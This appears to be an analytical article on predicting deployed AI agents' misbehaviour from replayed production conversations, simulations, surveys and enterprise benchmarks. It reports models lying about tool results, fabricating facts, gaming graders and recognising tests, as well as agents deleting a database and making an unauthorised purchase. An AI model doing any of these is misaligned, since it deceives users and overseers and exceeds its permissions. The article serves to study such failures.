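Simulated users may not behave like real ones, but a company that already runs a model has records of what its real users wrote. With a method it calls *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI replays such records through a new model to forecast how often the model will misbehave, then checks the forecast after release. OpenAI's study didn't use HELM, BIG-bench, MT-Bench or AgentBench, but it shows how accurate a forecast can be when the test inputs come from production.

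### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
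4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates.

If the refund shop did this, it might give the new model a real conversation in which a customer reports a cracked kettle, the old agent asks for a photograph and the customer sends one. The new model would write the next reply, and a grader would check, for instance, whether it claimed to have looked up the order when it hadn't.

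The OpenAI team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The team used the GPT-5 conversations only as starting points, so it made three forecasts, one for each later model, the first two in retrospect. Each forecast covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing hateful text or lying about the results of a tool.

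GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses some kind of lie, that lie is missing from both rates and doesn't count as a forecasting error. The results therefore show how well the simulation predicts the rate of misbehaviour the grader detects, which may differ from the true rate.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were too high or too low by a median factor of 1.5. If an agent sends 50,000 replies a month and misbehaves in 2 of every 10,000, it will misbehave about 10 times a month, and a forecast with that error would predict either 15 cases or about 7. That is close enough to plan how many staff should check the agent's work, but half of the forecasts were further off, and a few were much worse.

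The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
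| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which is useful to know before releasing an agent. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. With an error of that size, the shop in the example would have expected one case every two months and had 10 a month.

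OpenAI could have skipped the simulation and assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. In the rates that Williams and colleagues print for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, this no-change forecast is also off by a median factor of about 1.5, and by a factor of about 5 at worst. The team reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across the three releases, on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates.

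The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model. However, the company can't know in advance which rates will change that much, so it can't choose the better forecast for each one.

### What the team registered in advance

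The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The main results use these later forecasts, which came after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results, so the team could not have adjusted them to fit the outcome.

The team had also registered two statistical tests, one comparing the simulation with the no-change forecast and the other with *Challenging Prompts*, a set of difficult test questions that OpenAI already used. For each test, the table gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

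| Forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors in the comparison data | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team found those errors only after seeing the results and warns against treating the last figure as confirmation. None of the three versions gives good evidence that the simulation beats the no-change forecast overall. The evidence that it beats Challenging Prompts is better, but not strong.

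### The 92% and the 54%

In the study's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The cases come from all three releases and include only content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as sexual or violent text, because Challenging Prompts doesn't cover misbehaviour such as lying about tools.

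Challenging Prompts consists of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. In its system card for GPT-5.4, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI warned that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic. The team used this stress test as a forecast by checking whether the new model failed more or less often than the old one. Forecasting better than Challenging Prompts doesn't show that the simulation would forecast better than the four benchmarks, which measure other things.

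The gap between 92% and 54% also depends on very few cases. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremist content, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the baseline predicted neither a rise nor a fall. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the baseline in 7. The remaining difference comes from two forecasts about help with violent crime. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 cases and the baseline in 9, about as many as expected from guessing.

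Still, the misses on extremism show a weakness of fixed tests. A test that every model passes can't detect a change like the more than fivefold rise in the live rate of extremist content between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Benchmarks on which the best models all score above 90% have a similar problem.

### Where the errors came from

To find out why some forecasts failed, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the live rates, so any difference came from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT, and says it has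 since fixed this difference.

Old conversations were a fair substitute for new ones over the few months between these releases, which is mildly good news about drift. But Williams and colleagues warn that past traffic may not resemble future traffic when a model gains new abilities or tools. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. They recommend replaying the most recent conversations.

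OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so a shop would need other tests for rare but ruinous mistakes. The study left out business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, all of which are common in agents' work.

More importantly, these forecasts cover misbehaviour, not task success. An agent that never lies about its tools can still refuse a valid refund. The simulation also regenerates only one reply. If the new model asks for an order number where the old one asked for a photograph, the recorded conversation doesn't contain the customer's answer. In early trials, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the misbehaviour forecasts, but forecasting task success would probably require it because a refund often takes several turns to settle.

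### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, may change the model's behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI's researchers write that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

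Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. First, they showed a separate copy of the model a complete record and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its behaviour. Third, they searched for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work.

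| Source of the records | Judged to be a test | States that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | almost 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench (fixing bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted while working. The copy of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. HELM and BIG-bench contain many exam-style questions, so a current model would probably recognise them just as easily.

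Recognising a test matters less when the test measures skill, because a model can't solve a maths problem just by recognising that it is in an exam. On a scale from 0 to 100, another language model rated metagaming's effect on GPT-5.2's decisions at an average of 50.5 in the scheming tests, 9.5 on SWE-bench and 0.25 on AIME. Evaluation awareness is therefore a bigger problem for predicting whether the refund agent will deceive a customer than for predicting whether it can calculate the right refund.

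### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because a single job can involve hundreds of tool calls. The files and services the agent used may have changed since the original run, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The refund shop, for example, couldn't let a candidate agent send real money during a test.

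The OpenAI team therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. The team started from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents and gave the simulator four aids: the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge also based on GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of real and simulated runs to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids, and in 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had all four.

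The team improved the simulator over eight rounds against a judge based on the same model, so a different judge might still detect the difference. Better evidence is that replaying GPT-5.4's own work produced roughly the same misbehaviour rates as its real use. The team also used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The study therefore shows that a realistic replay is possible for agents, but not yet that it predicts what a new agent will do.

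### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its production records, so the team repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts made with WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those made with recent production data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

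*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) ranked five OpenAI models twice on each kind of misbehaviour, by WildChat results and by live rates. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, which is direct evidence that a public test can help rank models by their behaviour in production, though with many mistakes.

For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold. WildChat is a poor source for predicting how an agent will behave over a long job, because it contains little agent work and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations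 have at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies. Among 11 models, their ranking almost exactly matched that of Petri, Anthropic's automated test for dangerous behaviour (Spearman 0.97). This shows only that the two tests agree, and nobody outside the other three companies could check the ranking against those companies' live traffic. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which may favour OpenAI's models.

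### Forecasts for a bank's support agents

The closest published forecast to the refund shop's problem comes from Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) had language models play customers of the bank's card-delivery agent and invent the tools' responses. A language-model judge then graded the conversations on points such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. They did this for four versions of the agent that Nubank had already deployed, and compared the grades with those of 1,000 real conversations per version. The versions differed in model, instructions and tools, so the comparison covered whole agents, not only models.

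The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. A random ordering would do at least this well one time in six, since 4 of the 24 possible orders are either correct or have only two neighbouring versions swapped. A simpler simulator, which only told a language model to act as a customer, ranked the best version last, so the quality of the simulated customers clearly matters. Even the better ones wrote too much. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 22% of simulated ones.

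The team then used simulation to develop a successor agent and ran an *A/B test*, which randomly assigned live customers to the old or new version. The share of cases settled without a human rose by 4.9 percentage points. Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of people who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, rose by 36.7 points. Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a company can raise satisfaction by passing hard cases to people, but here both measures improved.

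The new agent's results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence for the forecast. The new agent was the draft that did best in the simulation, out of several. The live test compared it only with the old agent, so it didn't test whether the rejected drafts would have done worse.

The same problem affects a second experiment, in which the team simulated over 16,000 conversations to choose among 29 combinations of models and settings. In simulation, the chosen model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, failed to retrieve the right status information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, and the team revised its instructions before the live test. In that test, the share of cases Qwen3.5 settled without a human was 8.8 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, with no clear change in satisfaction. The simulation helped find the retrieval weakness, but the live result can't show how well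 the simulation ranked the 29 options. Two of the paper's authors also work for the company that makes the simulator.

*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. It studies a system that proposes changes to online services, and finds a correlation of 0.67 between a language-model judge's scores for the proposals and the results of live tests. About 87% of the time, the judge scored a proposal that helped higher than one that hurt. The scores are a good forecast of which proposals will work, but the study doesn't test whether the judge could rank different agents.

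### How many past releases a forecast needs

A company can learn how far to trust its own tests by recording how each change to its agent affects the test score and live results. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Spotify researcher Schultzberg (2026) works out how to use such a record. Schultzberg argues that agreement with human graders isn't enough, because a test can grade every answer correctly and still measure something that doesn't affect the live outcome.

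In one of Schultzberg's invented examples, a support agent's test gains explain 60% of the variation in its live gains. If the company knew this relationship exactly, it could release a change without a live test when the test score rose by at least 2.94 percentage points. The risk that such a change did no good or made things worse would be at most 10%. The company could drop a change when the score fell by at least 3.02 points. About 80% of changes would fall between these limits and still need a live test.

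The relationship may be far weaker than that. Schultzberg had a language model score headlines from 183 past A/B tests at the website Upworthy, and found that differences in score explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effect on clicks. By the same rule, a headline would have needed to score 134 points higher on a 100-point scale to go out without a live test. But the model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and clear headlines don't necessarily attract clicks. A benchmark of general ability could likewise measure something that doesn't predict an agent's results at a refund shop.

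By this standard, OpenAI's three forecasts and Nubank's four versions are a short record. OpenAI's 20 kinds of misbehaviour give 60 comparisons across the three forecasts, but a fault in the simulation of one release can affect many of them at once. A company with a long record also has to keep checking it. Once the company releases changes based on a test alone, it no longer learns how they would have done in a live comparison, so Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of them to an A/B test anyway.

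## Reports from organisations that run agents

Few companies publish live results as OpenAI did when it checked its Deployment Simulation forecasts. Companies more often describe how they build and test their agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected such descriptions between April and November 2025 by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover 86 agents that were in production or in a pilot with real users.

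### Why most teams do without benchmarks

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams tested their agents without a benchmark, relying on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with answers from experts and four from material such as logs and support tickets. None of the 20 therefore used a public benchmark as its formal test.

Public scores may still have influenced which models the teams tried. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Teams generally took the most powerful models they could get and chose between them by testing them on their own work. They must have had some idea of which models those were, and leaderboards are an obvious source.

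The teams gave practical reasons for not having a benchmark. In regulated fields such as health insurance, there is little public data, and collecting and labelling examples can take months. One company that builds voice agents gives each client different tools and localised dialogue, so no single test would suit them all. Feedback can also be slow. A programmer can run a test suite on an agent's code within minutes, but an insurance team may learn of a mistake only when it has lost money or a patient's approval is late. None of these reasons came from comparing public scores with live results and finding the scores wrong.

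Some teams keep an old model running because a newer one breaks the workflow they built around it. Their prompts, scaffold and tests all depend on how the old model behaves. A model that ranks higher on benchmarks can therefore do worse in an existing agent, at least until the team adapts the scaffold.

According to the study's abstract, 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". But only 31 people answered that question, and they could choose several methods. Fifty-two per cent also chose LLM judges and 42% chose fixed rules. The 74% is therefore the share of teams that use human checks at all. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

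### Agents restricted until they work

According to the survey, 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of the agent's tasks in advance. Some give the agent read-only access to data. For example, one agent investigates faults in a company's systems and writes a report, but an engineer has to make the repair. Other teams make the agent work in a sandbox, where a program checks its changes before they reach the live system.

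Step limits can make a large difference to an agent's success rate. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and a single mistake ruins the job, an agent will complete 10 steps correctly 82% of the time and 40 steps 45% of the time. A person who checks the work every ten steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

These restrictions create a selection problem for anyone comparing benchmark scores with production results. Teams narrow an agent's job until the agent succeeds often enough, so its success rate reflects the restrictions as well as the model. Suppose the refund shop tries two models and lets each handle only the types of request it settles correctly at least 90% of the time.

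| Type of request | Share of requests | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| Disputed | 30% | 70% | 91% |
| Suspected fraud | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| All types | 100% | 76.5% | 88.3% |
| Types the shop allows | | 95.0% | 94.1% |

Model B is better at every type of request, and a benchmark with the same mix of requests would rank it first. But the shop gives model A only the simple requests, while model B also gets the disputed ones. A therefore has a slightly higher success rate in the shop's records, so the benchmark appears to have ranked the models in the wrong order. The shop would see B's advantage if it counted correct settlements as a share of all requests, which gives 47.5% for A and 75.3% for B.

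Human review also makes agents look more alike. If a reviewer corrects 80% of mistakes, 96% of refunds will be correct with an agent that is right 80% of the time, and 98% with one that is right 90% of the time.

A company can avoid the problem by giving both models the same requests under the same restrictions, as the OpenHands study did when it assigned users' conversations at random. Pan and colleagues could not do this with a survey. Their main results also exclude agents that never reached users, so they can't show that restrictions determined which agents succeeded. The research prototypes in their full survey took more steps than the deployed agents. This is consistent with teams tightening the limits before release, although the prototypes may also have been doing different work.

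### What an incident can prove

The payments company Klarna may have added a restriction of this kind after release. According to *From Lab to Liability*, a post by Prefactor, which sells software for monitoring agents, Klarna launched a customer-service agent in February 2024 and cut the average time to resolve a case from 11 minutes to 2. By mid-2025 it had moved to a mix of agents and people because the agent had quality problems on complex cases. If people now handle those cases, the agent's success rate has probably risen without any improvement in the model.

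Prefactor blames a benchmark that did not represent complex cases well enough, but doesn't name the benchmark or give the agent's score on it. Its account shows that an agent can be fast and still fall short on quality, but doesn't show that a benchmark had predicted a different result.

More dramatic failures have the same limitation as evidence. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, and OpenAI's web agent Operator made a purchase its user had not authorised. Each incident shows that the failure can happen in a released product with the safeguards it had at the time. The Operator purchase is enough to refute a claim that the agent always asks before it spends money, and it gives the refund shop a good reason to limit payments in its scaffold.

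A single incident can't show how often a failure happens without the number of sessions in which it could have happened. One deleted database in a thousand similar sessions would be alarming, and one in ten million much less so. The count of failures is also unreliable, because people report a deleted database but may never notice a refund that was 5 dollars too high.

An incident also doesn't show that a benchmark would have missed the problem. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks in which the agent could delete a live database. If the agent does so once in 10,000 such tasks, the chance of seeing the failure in one run of the benchmark is 2%. If it does so once in 50, the chance is 98%. Without the failure rate, nobody can tell which case applies to Replit. A tester could find out more by running the benchmark many times on the version of the agent that failed.

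Comparing several agents' incident rates with their benchmark scores would be more informative. Raw counts would mislead, because a widely used agent can have more incidents than a rarely used one even if it is safer.

### AlphaEval and companies' own tasks

Companies' ordinary work provides more systematic evidence than their accidents do. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned such work from seven companies into a benchmark of 94 tasks. They also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products.

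The team spent about a month with each partner company, because the first description of a job was often incomplete. A company that handles clinical-trial data asked for help with "converting Word documents to JSON". In meetings, the team learned that the agent would also have to identify the trial's phases, extract the rules for each visit, match them to fields in a form and check the constraints. The team and each company agreed on which part of the job to test, wrote reference answers where none existed, and revised the tasks three or four times.

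The grading method depends on the task. For purchasing decisions, a program checks whether the agent's choice meets the requirements at the lowest cost. For apps, an automated browser tests the features. Claude Opus 4.6 grades research reports against a list of points written by experts. In one recruitment task, the agent reads 24 CVs and picks six candidates, and a program compares those picks with the company's real interview decisions.

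Lu and colleagues tested six models with four commercial agent products as scaffolds, covering 14 of the 24 possible combinations. Scores are out of 100, with six fields of work weighted equally.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | – | 49.9 | – |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | – | – |
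| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.9 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 54.9 | – |

The scaffold changed the order of the models. GPT-5.2 was 11 points behind Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code but 5 points ahead of it in GitHub Copilot, a reversal that one score per model could not predict. But Claude Opus 4.6 came first in all three products that ran more than one model, so the best model was easier to identify than how the others ranked.

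Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The team ran the best combination three times and the others once. It reports a 95% confidence interval of 62.6 to 66.2 for the best combination, but that range is just one standard deviation either side of the average. A proper 95% interval from three runs would be about 60 to 69, which includes the scores of the same model in Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

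Opus may also have had an advantage because it graded many of the tasks. Two experts agreed with its judgements 85% and 90% of the time, but overall agreement can't rule out a bias towards its own work. Such a bias can't explain the whole lead, though, because in Claude Code, Opus was also 17 points ahead of the next model on purchasing and 11 points ahead on software, where the main checks are automated.

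Results varied even more between fields. The best score was 88 in purchasing but 39 in recruitment, where the average was 30. If the company in the example interviewed six of its 24 applicants, random picks would score 25 on average, so the agents were probably not much better than chance at guessing which applicants a company would want to meet. When no solution met all the requirements of a purchasing task, the agents usually invented a compromise instead of reporting the problem. A refund agent that did the same might make up an exception to the shop's policy.

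The top score of 64 doesn't by itself show the "research-production gap" that the paper describes, because a hard test can also produce low scores. The paper's main results compare the 14 combinations with each other but don't compare their ranking with a public one. A rough comparison is possible for two of the models. Kili Technology, a company that sells data-labelling and evaluation services, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 37.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a static test of expert knowledge. On AlphaEval, Opus scored more than 11 points higher than Gemini in both products that ran the two models. This reversal shows that the rankings can differ, but one pair of models is too few to show how often they do.

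AlphaEval is also a benchmark. Its tasks come from companies, and the team favoured combinations of model and product that its partner companies and research teams already used widely. But the agents worked in sealed containers rather than in the companies' systems, so even a perfect match with a public ranking would show only that two benchmarks agree. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), which states that traditional benchmark scores don't translate to real-world performance, has the same limitation. Its enterprise tasks may well be more realistic than older ones, but a disagreement between two benchmarks can't show which better predicts performance in production.

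Companies also change their standards. Several of AlphaEval's partners raised theirs during the study as agents improved, so work that was acceptable at the start might have failed by the end. A benchmark score can't predict acceptance for long if the company keeps changing its requirements.

### The origin of the 37% gap

Companies that sell evaluation and monitoring services often quote a much more precise result, that agents perform 37% worse in production than on benchmarks. If somebody had measured this across many agents, it would be close to what the refund shop needs for level prediction. But the figure comes from a comparison between two laboratory tests, as its trail of citations shows:

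1. Prefactor credits the figure to a 2026 analysis by Kili Technology.
2. Kili Technology credits it to research on CLEAR, a framework for evaluating agents by cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. In Kili Technology's *Agentic AI Benchmarks Guide*, the source has become "aggregated enterprise deployment data".
3. The CLEAR paper, Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, credits it to a technical report from Amazon Web Services (AWS), but lists the wrong authors.
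4. The AWS report is by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, and it contains no production results.

Shu and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a supervisor agent divides the work among specialist agents. All the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used 30 handwritten scenarios in each of three fields. One language model simulated the user and another simulated the tools' responses. GPT-4o checked each conversation against a list of statements, such as "the agent booked the right flight". A conversation counted as a success only if every statement was true.

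| Scenarios | Single agent | Team of agents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Mortgages | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Software development | 53% | 90% | 37 |

The 37% difference is the largest of the three and amounts to 11 of the 30 software scenarios. Part of it may come from the grading, because the researchers wrote the statements for the team and then reworded them for the single agent. For example, a statement that the coding agent delivers its code to the supervisor became a statement that the single agent delivers it to the user.

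Mehta correctly reports the 90% and the 53% to 60% as results for teams and single agents, but in the same sentence describes the 37% as a gap "from lab to production". A later account, Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, calls this gap the central finding of Mehta's study and says the study drew on production data from AWS and other companies. Mehta tested six agents on 300 tasks but did not measure a gap between lab and production. Another figure that often appears beside the 37%, a fall from 60% success in one run to 25% across eight, comes from tau-bench, which uses simulated customers.

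Mehta also claims that CLEAR scores predict "production success", with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. To measure success, fifteen people who lead AI deployments at companies looked at the agents' test results and rated how ready each agent was to deploy. They may be good judges, but this claim isn't based on live results either, so the correlation shows only that CLEAR scores match their opinions.

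The accuracy figures also contain errors. The paper reports an overall success rate of 72.3% for an agent based on GPT-4 and 70.3% for one trained on company tasks. But averaging the paper's success rates for the six kinds of task, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, gives 70.5% and 73.4%, which puts the agent trained on company tasks ahead.
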